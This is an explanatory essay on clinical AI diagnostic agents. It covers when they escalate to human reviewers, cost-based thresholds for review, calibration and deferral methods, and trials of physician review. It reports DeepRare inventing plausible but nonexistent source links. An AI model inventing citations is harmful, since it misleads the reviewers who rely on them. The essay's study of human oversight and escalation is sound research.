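Some agents attach sources to their reasoning so that a reviewer can check it. The best-known example is DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how its central language model uses specialised programs to standardise the patient's symptoms, search the medical literature, find similar cases and analyse genetic data. The model proposes several diseases, then searches again for evidence for or against each one. If it rejects them all, it collects more evidence. The output is a ranked list of diseases with a chain of reasoning and links to the sources.

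Ten physicians who specialise in rare diseases checked DeepRare's references in 180 cases, with three physicians reviewing each case. On average they judged 95.4% of the references accurate. The two main kinds of error were plausible web addresses that DeepRare had invented and sources about the wrong disease, which it cited when it had diagnosed the wrong disease.

The final article in *Nature*, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), describes the 95.4% as agreement with DeepRare's "reasoning chains". This overstates what the physicians in the preprint assessed. They graded whether each reference was reliable and relevant to the system's diagnosis, not whether it led to the diagnosis. A reference can meet both criteria even when the diagnosis is wrong, and DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in about 57% of cases when it worked from symptoms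 alone.

Evidence for each symptom would often help a reviewer more than a reading list for each disease. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) presents a system that traces the evidence for each clinical feature that could separate two competing diseases. The system covers far fewer diseases than DeepRare, but its output is closer to what a physician needs to decide between pleurisy and a clot.

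### What a reviewer can check anyway

A reviewer can still check the evidence itself, which is the same however the model reached its answer. She can phone the patient and ask when he had his operation. She can look at the X-ray, open the hospital letter, add up the Wells score and follow a link to see whether the article exists and supports the claim. If the evidence is wrong or missing, the conclusion needs another look, even if the model's reasoning is convincing.

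The physician can also test the agent's conclusion by changing one fact and running the case again, as the faithfulness studies do. For the woman with the pain in her side, the physician could add the contraceptive pill to a copy of the record and see whether pulmonary embolism moves up the list. If it doesn't, the agent is giving the pill too little weight. Correcting the record then won't protect the patient, and the physician would have to make the decision herself. Since language models can vary from run to run, she should repeat both versions a few times before drawing much from a difference.

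Whether explanations help physicians catch errors is a separate question, which trials with human reviewers can answer.

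## When should the agent escalate without being asked?

A reviewer can make these checks only on cases that reach her. If nobody questions the agent's conclusion, only a trigger that the operator set in advance can bring in a clinician before the conclusion takes effect. If triggers fire too rarely, patients are harmed, and if they fire too often, reviewers spend their time on cases that didn't need review.

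### Five kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a list of danger signs, such as sudden weakness on one side of the body. The agent escalates whenever one appears, whatever its diagnosis. Ordinary software should apply the list, because a language model can recognise a danger sign and still give the wrong advice. In a test, OpenAI's health chatbot, ChatGPT Health, identified early signs of respiratory failure in an asthma case but advised waiting, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Its suicide-helpline alerts also appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they intended to harm themselves.

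A list of danger signs can also give false reassurance when none of them is present. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that when chatbots rated emergencies too low, they had often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly, but justified a slower response because a classic sign, such as active suicidal intent, was missing. The agent should therefore use danger signs only to raise the urgency, and should not treat a missing sign as a reason to lower it.

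A scope trigger fires when a case falls outside what the agent has permission to do. If a condition in the agent's scope of practice fails, Liu and Liu would have the operator withhold the action, require approval for it, or suspend it. An agent tested only on adults should hand over a 15-year-old's case, even if her sore throat looks ordinary. Legion's hard stops in Utah work similarly. A condition can also concern the system itself. For example, if the link to the prescription records is down, the agent might lose its permission to rule out a clot.

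Conflicting information is another reason to escalate. A patient may say she takes no medicines while her prescription record lists a contraceptive pill. Dinc and Ardic would have the agent pass such inconsistencies to a clinician, but the agent can often resolve them by asking one more question. It should escalate if the answer doesn't resolve the conflict or if the patient can't safely wait.

The remaining two triggers are low confidence and high stakes, which the agent should weigh together. An agent that can't decide between two diagnoses has good reason to call a physician. So does an agent that is 98% sure a patient has no clot in her lung, because it will be wrong about one such patient in fifty, and some of those patients could die. If it is 98% sure that a rash is mild eczema, it can reasonably decide not to escalate.

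### A rule for when a review is worth it

Suppose the agent has reached a conclusion, and let:

- *p* be the chance that the conclusion is wrong
- *L* be the loss if a wrong conclusion takes effect
- *c* be the share of wrong conclusions that the reviewer corrects
- *w* be the share of right conclusions that the reviewer spoils by changing them
- *k* be the cost of the review, including the delay

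Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the agent's error survives with probability *p*(1 − *c*), and the reviewer introduces a new error with probability (1 − *p*)*w*. The expected loss becomes *p*(1 − *c*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*wL* + *k*. The review is worth having if this is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

*pcL* > *k* + (1 − *p*)*wL*

The left side is the harm the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs plus the harm it does. Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which the agent should escalate:

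*p* > (*k* + *wL*) / ((*c* + *w*)*L*)

Suppose an error is a loss of 100 units, a review is a loss of 2, and the reviewer corrects 70% of errors. If she never changes a correct conclusion to a wrong one, the threshold for escalating is 2/70, or 2.9%. If she does so for 1% of correct conclusions, the threshold rises to 3/71, or 4.2%. Even this low rate matters because most of the agent's conclusions are correct, so she has many chances to make one wrong.

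The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. The table keeps *c* at 70% and *k* at 2.

| Loss from an error (*L*) | Threshold if *w* = 0 | Threshold if *w* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.6% | 29.6% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.29% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.4% |

The agent that is 98% sure there is no clot has a *p* of 2%. It should keep the case if the harm from a missed clot is 100 and escalate if it is 1,000. Above 1,000, the threshold in the last column hardly falls. It can't go below *w*/(*c* + *w*), or about 1.4%, because at very high stakes the reviewer's mistakes become as harmful as the agent's.

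That floor assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm, which is often false. If a reviewer wrongly overrules "no clot", the patient has an unnecessary scan, which is far less serious than a missed clot. If the harm from wrongly overruling the agent is set at 10 and the harm from a missed clot at 1,000, the threshold falls from 1.7% to 0.3%. An operator should therefore be much more willing to escalate a reassuring conclusion than an alarming one.

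*c* depends on what information the reviewer has. A physician who read only the agent's notes on the woman with the pain in her side would probably miss the error. If she caught only 10% of such errors, the threshold for an error that costs 100 would be 20%, and a review would seldom be worthwhile. Phoning the patient might raise the cost of the review from 2 to 5, but if it brought *c* back to 70%, the threshold would be about 7%.

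Danger signs and scope limits in effect apply this rule in advance to situations where the stakes are plainly high or nobody has the data to estimate *p*. In all other situations, the agent needs an estimate of *p*.

### Why the chance of error is hard to estimate

The obvious source for *p* is the agent's own confidence. This works if the agent is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the conclusions it gives 90% confidence turn out to be right. An operator can compare the agent's confidence with confirmed diagnoses and adjust it if, for example, conclusions given 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time. The comparison has to include cases the agent didn't escalate, or it will miss the agent's confident errors.

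However, even a perfectly calibrated agent can report confidence that is useless for choosing which patients to escalate. For example, it could be right 80% of the time and report 80% confidence for every patient. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested were also overconfident. They chose the right level of urgency about 53% of the time, yet 95.6% of their confidence ratings were "high". They gave that rating to all 23 emergencies they missed, so a trigger based on their confidence ratings would have caught none of them.

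Another method is to give the model the same case several times and see how often its answers agree. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites studies in which repeated runs gave inconsistent answers and accuracy changed with the order of the facts. It therefore makes sense to shuffle the facts between runs. Disagreement is a useful warning, but every run starts from the same record, so consistent answers are only weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

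Disagreement with a different assessor can be a good warning too. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, experts diagnosed 200 hospital cases with the help of ConfiDx, a model trained to recognise diagnostic uncertainty. The model disagreed with 28 of the experts' 38 wrong initial diagnoses and with only 14 of their 162 right ones. Sending those 42 cases for review would have caught almost three-quarters of the errors. The experts made the first diagnosis in that study, though, and the figures may differ when the machine does.

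Conformal prediction is the most rigorous of the common methods. It produces a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to medical exam questions. For a diagnosis, one of their two versions would work like this:

1. Collect past cases with confirmed diagnoses.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model thought the truth unlikely.
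3. Find the cut-off that 90% of the scores do not exceed (with a small correction for the number of cases).
4. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and keep those at or below the cut-off.

If α is the error rate the operator will accept, here 10%, the guarantee is:

P(the set contains the correct diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so that any diagnosis with a probability of at least 15% stays in the set. The agent gives the woman a 70% chance of pleurisy, 17% of a strained muscle and 6% of a clot. The set contains pleurisy and the muscle strain, and a trigger that looks for dangerous diseases in the set doesn't fire. Once the pill is on record, the figures might be 50% for pleurisy, 30% for a clot and 10% for a strain. The clot is now in the set, and her case goes to a physician. (All these numbers are invented.)

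The guarantee holds on average across all patients but may not hold for a particular group. If one caller in a hundred has a clot, the sets could omit the clot for all of those callers and still contain the correct diagnosis for 99% of callers. An operator can reduce this risk by calibrating separately on patients who had clots, if there are enough of them. The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble the earlier ones, so it may fail when an agent moves from a hospital clinic to a phone service.

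The method as Machcha and colleagues used it also needs the model's probabilities for each answer. OpenAI doesn't release these for its reasoning models, so the researchers had to leave those models out of this part of their study.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes account only of the agent's errors, although a physician may do no better on the same case. Learning to defer is a family of methods that also model the clinician's errors. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea back to work in the 1950s on programs that could decline to answer. In the usual design, one component (the classifier) names a disease and another (the rejector) decides whether to use that answer or ask the clinician. During training, the system incurs a penalty whenever the one who answers is wrong. The ideal rejector hands over a case when:

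P(the clinician is right) ≥ P(the classifier's best answer is right)

The agent should escalate a case when a physician is more likely to diagnose it correctly. If the agent is 60% sure about a rare rash that physicians diagnose correctly 40% of the time, it should keep the case. If it is 95% sure about an X-ray that radiologists get right 99% of the time, it should hand the case over. A simple confidence threshold of, for example, 80% would do the opposite in both cases.

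This is the earlier escalation rule with *k* set to zero. The conclusion is right with probability *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*) after a review and 1 − *p* without one, so a review makes a right conclusion more likely when *pc* > (1 − *p*)*w*. Learning to defer has the advantage of estimating the reviewer's performance for each kind of case, while the simple rule uses an average.

Early learning-to-defer algorithms tended to send too many patients to experts. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the share of patients sent to experts fell from 69% to 36%. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct, stayed at 0.96.

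The best-known system of this kind is Google's CoDoC, from 2023. It works alongside an existing AI and doesn't analyze the images itself. Dvijotham and Cemgil explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023) that CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and whether the patient had the disease. A few hundred cases are typically enough. CoDoC works out at which scores the AI has been more accurate than clinicians. It usually accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a clinician.

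On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual workflow, in which two people read each scan, and missed no more cancers. It also cut the number of cases that clinicians had to read by about two-thirds. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five AI products tested. But these results were simulated using old records of clinicians reading every case in the normal way. A radiologist who received only the doubtful third of cases might read them more carefully or tire sooner.

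Later work has extended the idea to other diseases and more realistic reviewers. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that stages liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

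Mou and colleagues built a system that accounts for changes in a reviewer's accuracy during the day. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The system tracks whether the reviewer's recent answers were right and hands over fewer cases when her accuracy drops. It outperformed standard methods on three tasks, including chest X-rays, although the reviewers were simulated. In a clinic, the correct diagnosis may take weeks to emerge, which is too late for the system to adjust to the reviewer's accuracy that morning. An operator who knows that reviewers are less accurate in the late morning could also schedule a break for them.

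All these methods depend on the clinician and the AI making mistakes on different cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* warns against assuming this. Physicians make more errors when they are exhausted, while language models invent facts or accept a dangerous premise. But both can fix on a first impression, and a model trained on medical text may have picked up the reasoning habits that mislead doctors. If they make mistakes on the same patients, *c* is lowest where *p* is highest. The only way to find out whether they do is to have both assess the same cases.

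### Do language models escalate when they should?

The most widely reported test is the ChatGPT Health study mentioned above. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 variations, for example with a friend playing down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It also over-triaged 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

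The first figure is much less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it rests on only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and a physician who checked the cases didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately. The team then gave the same four cases to six other leading models in different formats.

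| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies scored as under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own words | One of four letters only | 21% |

Every free-text answer scored as a "miss" on patient-style messages recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers also gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a home test showed high ketones, so a fair test would have let the patient reply.

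An operator's escalation trigger therefore shouldn't depend on interpreting the agent's prose. The agent should also record its urgency level in a fixed field that software can read. This isn't entirely safe either, because a model may answer differently when it has to pick from set options. In a separate experiment on one asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option. A cautious operator could collect both kinds of answer and act on the more urgent one.

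When a single message contains all the relevant facts, chatbots seem to err mostly towards caution. The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, and 97.1% of their errors overstated the urgency. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting only 19.6% of those right. The clinicians who rated the same cases agreed only 63% of the time, so some of these errors are matters of opinion.

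Chatbots do much worse when a fact is missing. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) rebuilt real medical conversations so that the patient reveals information in up to three stages. At each stage, the model must choose whether to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or send the patient for urgent care. When the right step was to ask for more information, the eleven models tested did so only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead, which is the same kind of mistake as never asking a woman with chest pain about her medicines.

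Machcha and colleagues found a similar weakness in models when they removed important details from exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human annotators thought that abstaining was right in 78% of the altered questions they judged. When models abstained, they were justified 71% of the time, but they abstained in only 13% of the cases where they should have. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. When a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, nothing signals that someone should check it. Physicians seem to use the option to abstain more sensibly. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), they abstained more often from grading an answer as the questions got harder, but not all the models did.

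Newer models still have trouble judging when they know enough. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) had models follow a conversation between a clinician and a patient. After every two utterances, the model either named a diagnosis or waited for more evidence, which the paper calls "deferring" although it doesn't involve calling a human. A decision counted as right if the model named a correct diagnosis, or waited when its best guess would have been wrong. Random choices would score about 50%.

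| | 60 simulated ambulance calls | 69 history-taking interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| Small model trained for the task | 79.3% | 61.8% |

The two large models ran with their reasoning mode off, which may have lowered their performance. The small model has only 1.7 billion parameters, so its slight lead suggests that developers can train this skill directly. Part of its training gave it 1 point for a correct first diagnosis, −4.5 for a wrong one and −1.5 for never naming one. Under these scores alone, guessing is better than never naming a diagnosis only if the guess has at least a 55% chance of being right. The developers had to choose these penalties, just as an operator has to choose *L* and *k*. The small model is still far from ready for patients. An emergency medical technician who knew the correct answers rated 20 of its 60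 ambulance runs as harmful.

### Missed and needless escalations

An operator can make any trigger more sensitive so that it catches more emergencies, but it will usually produce more false alarms too. Hua and colleagues found this trade-off between models. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases and wrongly treated 16.5% of non-urgent cases as urgent. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 13.7% of urgent cases and gave false alarms in 8.3% of non-urgent ones. The table applies these rates to an imaginary phone service with 10,000 callers, 100 of whom need urgent care.

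| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and escalated | 86 | 90 |
| Urgent and missed | 14 | 10 |
| Not urgent but escalated | about 820 | about 1,630 |

GPT-5.5 would find four more emergencies than Opus but make about 810 more needless escalations, or roughly 200 for each extra emergency found. About 0.5% of the additional cases would be real emergencies. That is well below the 2.9% threshold for an error weighted at 100, but above the 0.29% threshold for one weighted at 1,000, provided that the reviewers introduce no errors. For a possible clot or stroke, 200 extra reviews could be justified. The difference between the two models is uncertain, since the test had only 51 urgent rounds, of which GPT-5.5 missed five and Opus missed seven.

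Making reviews cheaper changes the escalation threshold more than adjusting the model does. If a nurse could settle most cases in a two-minute call that cost 0.5 instead of 2, and still caught 70% of the errors, the threshold for an error that costs 100 would fall from 2.9% to 0.7%. The agent could escalate four times as many cases for the same money.

Needless escalations may also make reviewers less careful. Hua and colleagues cite research on hospital software in which clinicians overrode a large share of alerts, many of them inappropriate. Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of the emergencies in the shorter queue but only 50% in the one that is almost twice as long. They would then act on 45 of the 90 emergencies escalated by the more sensitive agent, but on 60 of the 86 escalated by the other. So an operator who lowers a threshold should check that reviewers still find as large a share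 of the errors as before.

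## Do human reviewers improve the agent's diagnoses?

Human reviewers don't reliably improve an AI's diagnoses. In the main trials so far, physicians who saw an AI's diagnosis usually did better than physicians who didn't, but no better than the AI alone, and sometimes their changes made its diagnoses worse. These results are relevant to two numbers in the escalation rule: the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer corrects (*c*) and the share of its correct conclusions that she changes to wrong ones (*w*). Both depend heavily on how the operator sets up the review.

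### Sixty acted consultations

Google's trial of g-AMIE, which leaves every diagnosis and all advice to a physician, comes closest to testing physician review of a diagnostic agent. Vedadi and colleagues used 60 scenarios, half of them about conditions that British guidance doesn't expect a physician assistant to handle alone. An actor played each patient in three text chats, one each with g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Under the same limits as g-AMIE, the human clinicians took a history, then wrote a note and a draft message to the patient, without telling the patient what they thought was wrong.

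Twenty more experienced physicians, with a median of 12 years in practice, reviewed and edited the cases in the "clinician cockpit", without knowing whether a human or an AI had taken the history. A third group of physicians rated the notes before and after the edits.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
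| Share of listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

An AI grader produced the figures in the first row by comparing each diagnosis with the scenario's answer. The physicians who rated the cases also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study.

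The last row matters most for anyone designing a review. The physician's edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in four of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios (6.7%) and lowered it in 13 (21.7%). A drop in quality doesn't always turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one, but the ratio is poor for a step that is supposed to catch errors. The raters thought the reviewer had made the right decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. They thought that she should have edited the message differently in 43.3% and that she hadn't had enough information to send one in the remaining 6.7%.

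Regression towards the mean may be part of the explanation. g-AMIE's diagnoses started out good and left little to improve, while the human clinicians' weaker ones gave reviewers more to fix. Reviewers also helped in ways that a diagnosis score doesn't measure. They consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented and improved its recommendations for follow-up care, although they tended to make its choice of tests worse.

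The set-up also limited the reviewers, who said in interviews that it gave them too little scope to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. A reviewer who suspected that g-AMIE had missed something could request a follow-up consultation but couldn't call the patient to ask. Reviewers had only the information the agent had, and less time to consider it.

Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the trial as a contest between AI and clinicians. Nurse practitioners and physicians don't normally take a history by text without giving their opinions, and neither they nor the reviewers had been trained to work this way. The patients were actors playing cases with known answers. Reviewers may also have made some edits for reasons the raters didn't share, such as billing. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funded the trial.

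### A hundred patients in Boston

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center then tried a newer version of AMIE on real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version gave patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician.

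A physician watched each chat live on a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if the patient asked, or if the physician saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm. No supervisor stopped a chat, but by the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so it can't show whether a supervisor would step in quickly enough when a patient was in danger.

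The supervisors spoke up in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE after it had mistaken a patient's past operation for an upcoming one, an error that could change a Wells score.

Eight weeks later, physicians checked the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had included it in its list in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Raters who didn't know the source found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and those of the clinicians who had seen the patients. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had big advantages, since they could examine the patients and read their medical records and AMIE's transcripts. They seem to have used this extra information mainly to choose sensible next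 steps.

In 16 of the 60 questionnaires that clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to look at AMIE's material before the appointment. Research staff had emailed it to them, outside the clinic's record system. An operator who relies on the next clinician to catch an agent's mistakes should check that the clinician opens the agent's notes.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that live supervision made anyone safer. Brodeur and colleagues call such supervision resource-intensive. A physician who watches every chat from start to finish saves no time, so live supervision is more suitable for testing an agent than for routine use.

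### Two opinions, compared afterwards

In both Google studies, physicians saw the AI's conclusions before committing to their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether this order matters in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases in an hour, along with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration.

In one arm, the AI gave its opinion before the physician wrote hers. In the other arm, the physician answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google or medical databases, then consulted the AI and could revise her answer. In both arms, the AI could then produce a table listing each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it.

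The idea was to keep the physician's and the agent's judgements separate until both had been made. People who see a suggestion before making up their own minds tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If a physician reads the agent's diagnosis of "viral pleurisy" and agrees, nobody can tell whether she would have reached it alone. If she has already written down "possible clot", the disagreement is visible and she has to explain it.

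Graders marked each answer on a 19-point scale that covered the diagnosis, the evidence for and against each possibility, and the next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians, then AI | 82% |
| AI, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract reports 90% for the AI alone, close to its median score of 89.5%. The difference between the AI and the physicians who used it was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two orders. The trial was large enough to detect a ten-point gap between the orders but not a three-point one.

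Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points, than those who assessed the case themselves first. The AI scored higher than the physicians did on their own, so staying close to its opinion usually helped. The average difference therefore doesn't measure how valuable an independent first assessment is when the AI is wrong. Consulting the AI later can also do harm, since scores in the group that worked alone first rose in 36% of cases after the physician consulted it but fell in 8%.

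The trial also found that the AI anchored on physicians' diagnoses. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and only 3% of the time when it hadn't. This happened despite instructions to disregard what the physician had written. An operator can avoid the problem by withholding the reviewer's opinion until the AI has produced its own.

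An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, with the same cases and an unmodified GPT-4, found no significant benefit for physicians, although the AI alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues credit the gains in the newer trial to how the AI and the physician worked together, since the AI itself was no better. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because it relies on comparing two separate trials, and the physicians in the second had more experience with chatbots.

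### When the AI is wrong

A reviewer is most useful when the agent has made a mistake. Averages over cases the agent mostly got right are a poor measure of how much reviewers help when it is wrong, so several researchers have planted errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the suggestions were wrong in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

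Physicians who received unaltered AI advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice included planted errors. This gap understates the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases contained none. If the second group did as well on those cases as the first group did, it was right in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice. The course and the freedom to ignore the AI evidently didn't fully protect physicians from its errors.

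An experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. In a study summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 scans with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

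The suggestions didn't come from a real product, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, though, because a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct answers in a row has less reason to look closely at the next one.

The reviewer's expertise and how easily they can check the diagnosis also matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than specialists do, and that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify. A general practitioner with no quick way to confirm an agent's diagnosis of a rare disease is therefore particularly poorly placed to catch an error.

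Pathologists in a recent trial were much harder to mislead. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 observations with AI assistance, of which only 32 (0.6%) became less accurate after the pathologist saw the AI's prediction. In 12 of these, the pathologist had clearly adopted an AI error. The 0.6% figure is low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times, but adopting 12 of 120 errors is still a far better record than that of the radiologists with the mammograms. Being able to look at the tissue may have helped the pathologists, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the radiologists could also look at their scans.

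Nearly all of this evidence comes from prepared material. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases rather than live consultations. The participants also knew they were in a study. A physician at the end of a long shift, with 40 cases waiting, may be easier to mislead than these trials suggest.

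### Do explanations help reviewers spot errors?

The evidence that an AI's explanations help reviewers find flaws in its reasoning is weaker than it first appears.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

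Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Their own figures on wrong diagnoses give little support for that. Where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in the following shares of cases:

| What the radiologist saw | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
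| A ranked list of five | 80.0% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were no better at resisting its wrong answers than those who saw only a diagnosis. But GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%) or a list (65%, counting only the top diagnosis). When the analysis included only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant.

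The result for ranked lists is a problem because a careful agent should record alternative diagnoses. Listing them may make a wrong answer look more thorough. One remedy is to show the reviewer the agent's list only after she has written her own.

Two other studies had similar findings. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations didn't remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. AMIE's records showed that its confidence rose as each conversation went on, whether or not it was right, so Brodeur and colleagues doubt that giving physicians its reasoning would improve their diagnoses. They also thought the reasoning was too long to read before an appointment.

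Citations look more promising, because a reviewer can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

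When a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, she kept her own in 23 of 25 cases if she thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned sources to physicians at random, so the gap may partly reflect questions that made the wrong answer persuasive. But a link to a textbook seems to make reviewers less careful, even when the textbook doesn't settle the matter.

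The counts that Chanda and colleagues publish also make it possible to work out how these physicians would have done as reviewers of CORA.

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%), a higher share than the physicians got right with its help. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors, so *c* was about 34%, and changed 67 of its 644 correct answers to wrong ones, so *w* was about 10%. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 24% of cases, and CORA was wrong in 12.5%.

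All 31 corrections came from physicians who had answered the question correctly before they saw CORA's answer. In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA both started wrong, no physician found the right answer by studying CORA's sources. In 61 of the 67 cases where CORA was right but the final answer was wrong, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's.

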